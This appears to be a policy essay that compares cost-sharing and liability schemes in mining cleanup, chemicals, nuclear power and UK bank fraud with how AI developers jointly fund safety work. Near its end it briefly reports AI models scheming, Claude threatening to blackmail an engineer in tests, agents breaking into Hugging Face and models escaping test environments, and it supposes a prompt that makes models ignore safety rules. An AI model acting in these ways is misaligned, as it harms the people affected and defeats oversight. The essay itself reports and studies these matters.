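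Trout Unlimited, a conservation group that wanted to clean up mine waste near trout streams, spent two decades asking Congress to fix this. President Biden signed the Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act of 2024 in December of that year, over the objections of some environmentalists, as Northey (2024), in *Biden signs good Samaritan abandoned mine cleanup bill*, reported. The law lets EPA give volunteers permits that protect them from liability, within narrow limits:

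- EPA may grant at most 15 cleanup permits, and the pilot programme ends after seven years. It may also grant up to 15 permits for taking samples.
- The volunteer must have had no part in creating the waste, must never have owned or operated the site, and must not be liable for it under any law.
- If EPA finds a responsible owner or operator who can afford the cleanup, it has to refuse the permit.
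- The mine must not have operated after 11 December 1980 or be on the Superfund priority list.
- The project must pose a low risk to the environment, and it can't involve opening, plugging or otherwise altering the mine entrance.
- The volunteer must show that it has the money to finish the job, or get someone to guarantee it.

The rule about mine entrances excludes some of the worst pollution, which flows out of old tunnels. It also excludes accidents like the one in 2015 at the Gold King mine in Colorado, where a crew working for EPA released about three million gallons of contaminated water into a river.

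A volunteer that follows its permit is protected from penalties, lawsuits and cleanup costs under CERCLA and the Clean Water Act, including claims by others for contribution. The protection covers pollution from before and after the project, and it continues after the permit ends. If the volunteer violates the permit and leaves the site measurably worse than before, EPA must require it to restore the earlier conditions, and the volunteer loses the protection if it doesn't comply. The protection applies only to those two federal laws and the state and tribal rules made under the Clean Water Act, so a farmer downstream could probably still sue over careless work under ordinary state law.

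On 9 September 2026 EPA granted the first cleanup permit, to Trout Unlimited, for the Bodie Mine in Washington State. Miners dug gold there on and off until the 1940s, and according to EPA, about 104 tons of waste a year had washed into Toroda Creek since then. The current landowner had no connection with the mining. The first meetings took place in October 2025 (Willis, 2026, *Bodie Mine Project*), so the permit took about eleven months, although government agencies had already done much of the preliminary engineering. Contractors removed 790 tons of waste and contaminated sediment from 400 feet of the creek for about $500,000. They had restored the stream's bed and banks by 21 November (Nadvornick, 2026, *Abandoned Okanogan County mine first to benefit from new federal Good Samaritan law*).

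EPA (2026) plans to grant all 15 permits and have work under way within two to three years. Corey Fisher of Trout Unlimited told Mehaffey that his group might apply again for the 2027 season and that he expected state agencies to apply in 2027 or 2028. Even if all 15 projects succeed, they will cover only about one in 7,000 hazardous sites. The backers intend them to show that volunteers can do the work safely, after which Congress might extend the law.

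### Repaying the cost and limiting the risk

CERCLA's cost recovery addresses the cost of a cleanup, while the mines law addresses the liability risk. Suppose a conservation group faces a $500,000 cleanup and a 2% chance of a $20 million liability if it works on the site. The risk adds $400,000 to the expected cost. Full repayment of the $500,000 would still leave the group exposed to a liability that could bankrupt it. A liability shield would remove that risk, but the group would still have to raise the $500,000.

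Trout Unlimited had nobody to bill, since the law applies only where no responsible party can pay. It raised the money from an EPA grant programme, Washington's environmental agency, a local conservation district, the Rivian Foundation and Kinross Gold, a mining company. The law makes such projects eligible for certain federal grants. On federal land, a volunteer may also sell material recovered from the waste to help cover its costs, but any money left over goes into a government fund. Mehaffey reports that funding is the next obstacle.

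Shielding volunteers from liability is attractive because it costs the government almost nothing. But a protected volunteer has less to lose by being careless, and anyone harmed by the work bears the consequences. Congress addressed this by limiting the permits to low-risk work and requiring officials to approve each plan beforehand. Repayment, by contrast, can be expensive for the party billed, but it leaves the payer fully responsible for its own mistakes.

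Either rule can also reward people who helped cause the problem, if it covers them. CERCLA lets polluters claim reimbursement, though a judge can leave them with their own share of the cost, while the mines law excludes them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pollution mostly stays where someone put it or moves along a route that engineers can follow. Land registers name past owners, and chemical tests can often match waste to the business that produced it. Aviall knew who had previously run its sites. Responsibility can be harder to trace in AI, because a flaw in widely used software sits in thousands of copies at once, and several companies may share responsibility for damage done by an AI agent. A company seeking repayment might spend more on proving who was at fault than on the repair.

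CERCLA also lists in advance who is liable, whether or not they were careless. Federal law has no comparable list for AI, so developer A would still have to show that B had a duty to fix its connector.

An eleven-month wait for a permit can be acceptable for mine waste that has been washing into a creek for eighty years, but not for a software flaw that attackers are already using. The national plan has a shorter procedure for emergencies, and an AI version would need to make that procedure the normal one. It could still settle some things in advance, such as which tests a repair must pass, whom the repairer must notify and which costs qualify for reimbursement.

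Owners of contaminated land often have their own reason to clean it, because they want to sell or build on it. Aviall sold its four properties while still responsible for the cleanup. Nobody can sell the benefit of alignment research in this way. A rule modelled on CERCLA would also exclude that research, because CERCLA reimburses work on an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance, not general research into better methods. Such a rule for AI could cover patches and the restoration of damaged systems.

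The mines law's provision for restoring a site to its earlier condition might work better for software than for mines. A mine volunteer may have to rebuild a stream, while engineers can often return a program to its previous version in minutes, provided the update has not altered any data. But the law's test for who counts as a volunteer would be hard to copy. It is easy to check that a fishing group had nothing to do with a gold mine that closed in 1945, whereas an AI company that offers to repair a common piece of software may have written part of it, may have profited from it, or may compete with the firm that maintains it.

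## Safety funding and loss sharing in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

Superfund bills companies for cleaning up sites they have owned, used or sent waste to. In some industries, a company also loses money when a competitor fails, because customers and regulators blame the whole industry or because the law spreads the loss. Such companies have a reason to pay for one another's safety. American chemical companies tried a voluntary code, American nuclear operators combined peer inspection with shared insurance, and British banks moved from a voluntary code to a compulsory rule.

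### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, which had about 180 members a decade later, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

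The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, from waste reduction to emergency planning. The codes specified procedures but let companies choose their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

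A company can join such a programme and still free-ride on it. Suppose 100 members can each spend $5 million on cleaner plants, and each project improves the industry's reputation enough to earn every member $200,000. If all of them do so, each gains a net $15 million. A member that secretly skips its project gains $19.8 million and can still advertise its membership. Membership also protects the company after an accident, when it can point to the code as proof of care. The worst polluters therefore have the most to gain from joining.

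King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report under Superfund after smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant with that many employees in its part of the industry.

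Large, well-known companies joined more often, as Olson's theory predicts for those with the most reputation to protect. So did companies that polluted more than similar ones. After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

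Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have led activists and regulators to focus on companies outside it. If so, members paid for a programme that mainly reduced their competitors' emissions.

Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce joined to get advice, they would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking for reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up a plant there, the company has more reason to join, since it has to do some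 of the work anyway. That pressure should not directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant pollutes more or less than similar plants, the difference can be attributed to membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years' progress. Their earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and also found no average reduction, with increases of 7% to 9% in some calculations, so the size of the harm is uncertain. They assumed that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another. This is a strong assumption about a programme meant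 to spread good practice, and they ran statistical checks on it.

Membership does seem to reduce accidents, but it is unclear by how much. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year.

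A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its staff, so members had their own reasons to follow the advice on accidents, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A joint AI safety programme without penalties might similarly be good at spreading methods that keep members' products working but bad at reducing harm to outsiders.

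From 2005 the programme required members to have an outside certifier check their compliance. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. King, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writes that effective programmes have impartial checks and use pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline members. The certification result fits the idea that checks achieve little without that pressure, although the programme may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent.

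### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened the future of every American operator. Later that year the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund through membership dues. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

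About every two years, a team of the institute's staff and engineers from other operators visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the other companies learn them. Keeping the grades from the public makes it easier for operators to admit problems, but it also means the public can't check the inspectors' work.

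The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. In 1980 the operators formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to members' own plants and part of the cost of buying electricity while a damaged plant is shut. It requires members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants, so an operator that the institute expelled could soon have trouble keeping its licence.

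A third arrangement, under the Price-Anderson Act, covers harm to the public. Each operator buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to pay part of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, with no more than about $25 million per reactor due in any year. Congress added this shared charge in 1975, before the Three Mile Island accident. No accident has yet been costly enough to trigger it.

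If an accident did $10 billion of damage and the scheme included 95 reactors, the excess would be $9.5 billion and each reactor's owner would pay $100 million. A badly run plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year would therefore cost the owner of every other reactor an expected $100,000 a year. That comes to $9.4 million a year across the other 94 reactors, so an inspection programme that halved the risk would be worth $4.7 million a year to their owners. Few of them would pay for it alone, so it helps to have an institute that can collect dues from all of them.

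But the owner of the damaged reactor also pays only $100 million of the excess for that reactor, just over 1%. The charge gives operators a reason to watch one another, but protects each from most of the cost of harming the public. An operator's main financial reason to be careful is that it could lose its own plant. The act also limits the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond the limit.

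The effect of these arrangements on nuclear safety is harder to determine. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in 1994 and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. Either could explain much of the improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that programmes in concentrated industries are hard to evaluate because almost every company joins at the same time. Every American operator belonged to the institute, so researchers could not compare members with non-members.

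There is better evidence that operators took the institute seriously. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice given its own assessments to the commission, which then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

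Peer inspection still missed serious problems. In 2002, after more than twenty years of inspection visits, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

King and Lenox think the institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer members, and they competed less because governments regulated electricity prices. An operator could often pass the cost of dues and premiums on to its customers without losing them to a rival. The commission also backed the institute as an outside auditor that could punish operators. AI developers are similar in number to nuclear operators, but they compete much harder and have no comparable regulator.

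### A compulsory mutual for AI developers

Trout's proposal for AI insurance draws on the nuclear example. Insurance normally makes a company less careful because the insurer pays for part of any accident, an effect called moral hazard. An insurer can offset it by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover dangerous practices or paying for research into prevention. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

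He expects the largest gains for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because competition does little to prevent these and the company may be unable to pay for them. A developer with $5 billion of assets loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. If the law requires the developer to insure for $50 billion, an insurer stands to lose the rest and has a reason to make the developer take care.

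Critics point to insurers that failed at this job, some by charging too little for risky business to win customers and others by encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Trout accepts that the outcome depends on the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks this is unlikely unless the law requires developers to buy such insurance. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, and warns against a broad requirement that covers routine risks.

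Suppose five developers belong to such a mutual, and a $50 million research project would lower each one's expected insured losses by $15 million. No developer would pay for the project alone, but the mutual would, because it would save $75 million in claims. The five would share the cost through their premiums. Because the law would require all five to be insured through the mutual, none could leave the others to pay, and the government would not have to choose which safety research to fund.

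The mutual would still decide how much research to fund. A law that requires insurance does not require the insurer to do research, and members might vote against a project that helped a rival more than it helped them. The mutual would also count only the losses it covers. If its policies paid out at most $20 billion, reducing the chance of a $500 billion disaster would be worth no more to it than reducing the chance of a $20 billion disaster by the same amount.

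Trout also considers the objection that nobody can price the risk of frontier AI, which has no record of catastrophic claims. A mutual makes this easier to manage because it can return money to members if premiums turn out too high and charge them more if premiums turn out too low. Charging members more helps little if a disaster bankrupts them too. Trout finds that this kind of insurance works best when the law makes one party liable whether or not it was careless. For AI, that would mean deciding in advance whether the developer, the application builder or the deploying company is liable.

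### Bank transfer fraud in the UK

Nuclear operators have never had to pay one another's public liability claims, but British banks share losses from fraud thousands of times a month. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder and emailing an invoice. The money usually goes from the victim's bank to an account that a criminal controls at another bank, and either bank might have stopped the fraud.

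Under a voluntary code that began in 2019, participating banks agreed to repay fraud victims who had taken reasonable care. According to Payment Expert (2025), only ten firms joined. Payment Expert (2026) reports the regulator's finding that, shortly before repayment became compulsory, the 14 largest banking groups repaid 60% of the money their customers lost. The highest and lowest repayment rates among them were 61 percentage points apart. A bank that had not joined could let fraudsters open accounts while other banks repaid the victims.

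On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator required firms to repay scam victims for most transfers between UK accounts, with the cost split equally between the sending and receiving firms. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A firm may deduct up to £100 from a claim and may refuse customers who were very careless. The rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In the first three months, 60 firms repaid victims.

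If a fraudster takes £8,000, each bank now pays £4,000. For the receiving bank, a £3,000 check that would stop the fraud is now worth making. A sending bank that used to repay its customers in full would have saved £8,000 by stopping the payment and now saves only £4,000, so it has less reason to guard against its own customers being tricked. It also has a new reason to look for fraudsters among its account holders, because it now pays half when they receive the stolen money.

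The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the first year. Losses over the main UK transfer system were on average 21% lower each month than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks repaid a larger share of a smaller total, so their repayments stayed about the same. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

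Published repayment rates differ because they count different losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure than Frontier Economics because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, includes business and international payments. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports UK Finance's most recent figures.

| Share of money repaid | Losses counted | Period | Source |
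|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | All APP scams on the main transfer system | Before the rule | Frontier Economics |
| 65% | The same | First year of the rule | Frontier Economics |
| 88% | Claims that qualify for repayment | October 2024 to March 2026 | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 62% | All APP scams that banks reported | First half of 2025 | LBC |
| 65% | The same | First half of 2026 | LBC |

The first two rows give the fairest before-and-after comparison. Repayment became more common, but rates still vary widely between firms. Frontier Economics found rates from 21% to 94% under the new rule, though some of that range comes from differences in how firms record claims.

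The regulator sees no sign that expecting repayment has made customers careless, as some people had feared, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. This is weak evidence about the long run, because only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rule, and it gave the others no reason to take more risks.

The rule's effect on fraud itself is less certain. It applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Its main evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, and that firms said the rule had led them to strengthen their controls. But a firm with an unusually bad year in 2023 would probably have improved anyway. Losses were also falling before the rule began. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) gives losses of £145 million for the first half of 2024, down 18%.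 Banks may have been preparing for the rule, which the regulator completed in December 2023, or fraud may have been declining for other reasons.

UK Finance disputes that fraud has fallen, because its figures rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of fake investments may take months or years to notice, so some losses in UK Finance's 2025 figures date from before the rule, and the evaluation missed some scams from the rule's first year.

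UK Finance recorded losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. The delay cannot easily explain this rise, because losses from purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that don't exist, rose by 24%, and most buyers notice fairly quickly when a parcel doesn't arrive. Some of these cases fall outside the rule, but the rise suggests that the first year's improvement may not have lasted. Losses might also have risen even more without the rule.

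### The platforms that do not pay

The banks mainly complain that companies which help fraudsters reach their victims pay nothing. UK Finance says that 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began online and another 16% through telecommunications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026), the banks want the law to require technology and telecoms companies to contribute money, and want online marketplaces to verify sellers.

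Their argument is strong where a platform could stop the fraud more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a social media company could spend £500 to remove the advert behind an £8,000 scam. If two banks bear the whole loss, the company has little financial reason to do so. If it had to pay a third of the loss, about £2,667, it would remove the advert.

A three-way split would also reduce what each bank saves by preventing the fraud. A bank might spend £3,000 on a check to avoid paying £4,000, but it would not do so to avoid paying £2,667. For a similar problem, Varian proposed setting a standard of care and charging only the party that fell below it. Under such a rule, a platform might have to repay the banks if it left an advert up after a warning. This would preserve the banks' incentives in other cases, but someone would have to prove where each scam began and what the platform knew.

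The Payment Systems Regulator agrees that platforms should do more, and called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms companies when the evaluation came out. In December 2026 it plans to report on which platforms fraudsters use most and to consult on collecting that data every year (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Naming the platforms might put some pressure on them, but it would not make them pay.

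### Why members paid

| Scheme | Companies involved | Cost of another company's failure | Penalty for not doing one's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 180 | Damage to the industry's reputation | Almost none | Fewer accidents, no clear cut in pollution |
| Nuclear institute and mutual | A few dozen | Stricter rules, higher premiums and up to $158 million per reactor | Higher premiums, or a report to a regulator that can close the plant | Operators paid dues and accepted inspection |
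| Voluntary bank code | 10 | Repaying customers whose money went to accounts elsewhere | Little | Repayment depended on the victim's bank |
| Compulsory bank rule | 60 in the first three months | Half of each qualifying loss | Action by the regulator | Repayment rose |

Shared losses alone were not enough to make a voluntary program work. Chemical companies knew after Bhopal that they would suffer for one another's accidents, but members of the industry's voluntary program still did no better than non-members at cutting pollution. The number of companies matters most when nobody can force them to pay. The few dozen nuclear operators could watch one another closely and notice when one got a bad grade. Once the law compelled repayment, 60 firms took part without needing to know one another.

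The threat of expulsion persuades a company to pay only if it needs something that membership provides. A chemical company that left the programme lost a logo and a seat at some meetings, whereas a nuclear operator could lose its insurance. Trade associations also have limited power to create such penalties. King and Lenox note that American competition law often restricts how far companies can punish a competitor for breaking a joint agreement. In nuclear power, the mutual could charge more and the commission could close a plant, so the institute did not need to impose the most severe penalties itself.

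Both schemes that got companies to pay reliably had government backing. Nuclear power had all the favourable conditions, so we cannot tell from its history which of them was essential. British banking offers better evidence about compulsion, because the same industry faced the same kind of fraud under a voluntary code and then under a compulsory rule. The share of losses repaid rose by 11 percentage points, but the rule also made receiving banks pay half, so compulsion may not explain the whole rise.

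AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably lead to stricter rules for all. But they would face no penalty for leaving a standards body they set up themselves. Such a body would start out closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute, unless insurers, large customers or a regulator made membership a condition of something developers need.

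## What AI developers have jointly funded

AI developers have jointly funded safety work mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million since October 2023. They also share research, tools and warnings about attacks without charge. Three of them are planning a standards body that would probably cost far more than the fund.

### The AI Safety Fund

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, the Forum's aims include advancing safety research, working out best practices and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and other companies.

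The fund followed three months later. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four founding companies as funders, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It does not list how much each gave.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. In April 2024 it began awarding grants to researchers it had approached, for new ways of testing what models can do and how dangerous they are. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money could go only to research on models that a developer had already deployed. This excluded models still in training or used only in-house.

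The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two benchmarks the fund had paid for by June 2025. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with photographs, on solving practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio offers its questions to safety teams, regulators and academics, and Nemesys was waiting for a review of whether its prompts would help an attacker. Limits on access make such tests a little less like a public good, but any developer with access saves the cost of writing its own.

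The forum is also paying for a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices attempt a biological procedure with help from either an AI model or the internet alone, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps. One good study can serve every developer, so it is an obvious candidate for joint funding.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. The group that represents the companies now manages grants for research on their products. An independent administrator would give outsiders more reason to trust the choice of projects, although nothing suggests that the forum has steered money away from projects that could be awkward for the companies.

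The larger round for which figures exist came in December 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 grantees received more than $5 million in total, or roughly $450,000 each on average. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals submitted in response to calls it had issued about a year earlier. Among the grantees, Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming by AI agents without seeing inside the model. The California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones, and the University of Illinois is studying the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer.

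The forum has said it will spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, but it has not said how much remains. If the fund raised $10 million and the 11 grantees received $5 million, the other $5 million also had to cover the first round of grants and the cost of running the fund. Little can be left unless the total was well above $10 million, and the forum has not announced a new round of contributions.

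### How much the companies gave

Even if the four companies had supplied the whole $10 million in equal parts, each would have paid $2.5 million over three years, or about $800,000 a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and Microsoft reported about $245 billion for its financial year ending that June. Together, they took in $10 million about every nine minutes.

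Comparing contributions with revenue is crude, since most of that revenue has nothing to do with frontier AI. Safety spending would be a better basis for comparison, but the four companies do not publish comparable totals. A payment to the fund of $800,000 a year would be 4% of a $20 million safety budget, but only 0.4% of a $200 million one. The split between company and philanthropic contributions is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the company that gains most pays most, as Olson's theory predicts.

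A small joint fund shows that very little safety work goes through a jointly funded institution, but it does not prove that the companies are free-riding, because much of the work has to be done on a company's own models by its own staff. A single philanthropic funder has given more to one research group. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

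AI developers can fund a common cause quickly when they benefit from it. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme that helps mathematicians use and check AI-produced results. Their combined $10 million is about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its funders. Part of Anthropic's share is computing power and access to its model Claude, so it probably costs the company less than $5 million. The programme will also examine results that OpenAI had just published. Both companies gain public credit and better-informed users, the sort of private benefit that makes a firm contribute more.

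### Warnings, tools and published research

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to tell one another about threats to their models and flaws in them. The Forum lists this information sharing as an initiative alongside the fund and issued a progress update in February 2026. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check what a member must report, how soon, or what happens if it fails to do so.

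Suppose one member spends $50,000 finding a prompt that makes several companies' models ignore their safety rules. Telling five other members costs almost nothing. It could save each of them the same $50,000 and prevent the harm done before they would have found the prompt themselves. Private sharing also keeps the prompt away from attackers, who read published papers. But it makes the warning a club good, available only to members. A developer outside the forum does not hear about the problem, and attackers can then move to its model.

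Sharing information among members should also be easier to sustain than a money fund. Members can see when one of them takes warnings for years without giving any, and they can stop sharing with it. Many players in public goods games behave similarly, contributing as long as others do.

Developers publish other safety work, which rivals can use without paying. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another to provoke bad behaviour, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content under a safety policy the user writes. Anthropic has also published its method for training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles.

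Nobody has a good way to put a price on in-kind contributions. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million on a method for catching deceptive answers from its own model, and $100,000 on writing it up and releasing the code. Four rivals would otherwise have spent $3 million each to develop the same method. The laboratory could say it had contributed the $3.1 million it spent or the $12 million it saved the others. Friedmann, who would not reward people for work they did for their own benefit, would presumably count only the $100,000. Any comparison of in-kind giving between companies depends heavily on which of these methods it uses.

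### Why laboratories publish or withhold safety work

Publishing helps a laboratory recruit researchers, who want credit for their work. It can also reassure business customers and make the laboratory's own methods the standard. Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and the result may be minor.

Some of the laboratory's reasons for withholding the method are commercial. If keeping it would bring an extra $500,000 in profit, the laboratory will do so even though the method is worth $12 million to its rivals. The rivals would gladly pay $1 million for it, but they would have to know a good deal about it before agreeing to a price, and by then they might no longer need to buy it. Reimbursement after publication would avoid this problem, but current law gives the laboratory no claim to it.

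Publication can also bring bad press. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer, and some people complained that the press had punished the one company that was open about such behaviour. Rivals might conclude that it is safer not to publish. A laboratory may also fear that publishing a flaw will attract regulators, especially if it has no fix to offer.

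The argument for withholding work is stronger when the work would make models more capable or show attackers how to get past safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding work for this reason or to protect its lead, because the company says nothing in either case.

Accounts from inside the companies suggest that practice varies. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former staff thought the company had become wary of helping competitors. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. These are a few people's impressions, and some concern research in general. They show that some safety work stays inside companies, but not how much of it would have been useful to rivals.

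The forum could reduce some of these obstacles by sharing research privately among its members. A company's lawyers and press office have less reason to worry about showing research to five rival safety teams than about publishing it. However, academics and smaller developers would not see the research, and they are the least able to pay to repeat it.

### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027,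 without government oversight.

The companies originally wanted the federal government to have a role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

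The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 writes that it would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. It had discussed well-known people for the top posts, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

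The model for the new authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA gets most of its money from members' fees, and US law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. The AI companies can charge similar fees, but they cannot make membership a legal requirement. Stan notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers the new authority would have.

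Hassabis wrote that the money would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, because testing needs expert staff and a lot of computing power. The three companies have not set out a budget or a way to divide it. The US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An authority as large as the British institute would therefore cost about $80 million a year. If three founders split that equally, each would pay about $27 million a year, more than two and a half times everything the AI Safety Fund has raised. Six members would each pay about $13 million a year.

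How the authority charged developers would affect how well it worked. Suppose it tested 20 models a year at $4 million each. With a fee per test, each developer would pay for what it used, but could save money by submitting fewer models. Equal dues would remove that incentive but be a heavier burden on small developers. If the standards were public, a company that didn't join could follow them, and say so, without paying.

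Meta and the developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. That is a serious gap where safety depends on the weakest link. 李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and expressed doubts, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation in response to public worry.

As of early December 2026, the new authority appears not to have started work. When the companies that signed the White House's AI accord met officials on 3 December, they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. They would have had less reason to do so if the authority had been running. Any report that it has launched needs confirmation from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

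### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: technical controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duties. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had gone beyond their test environments.

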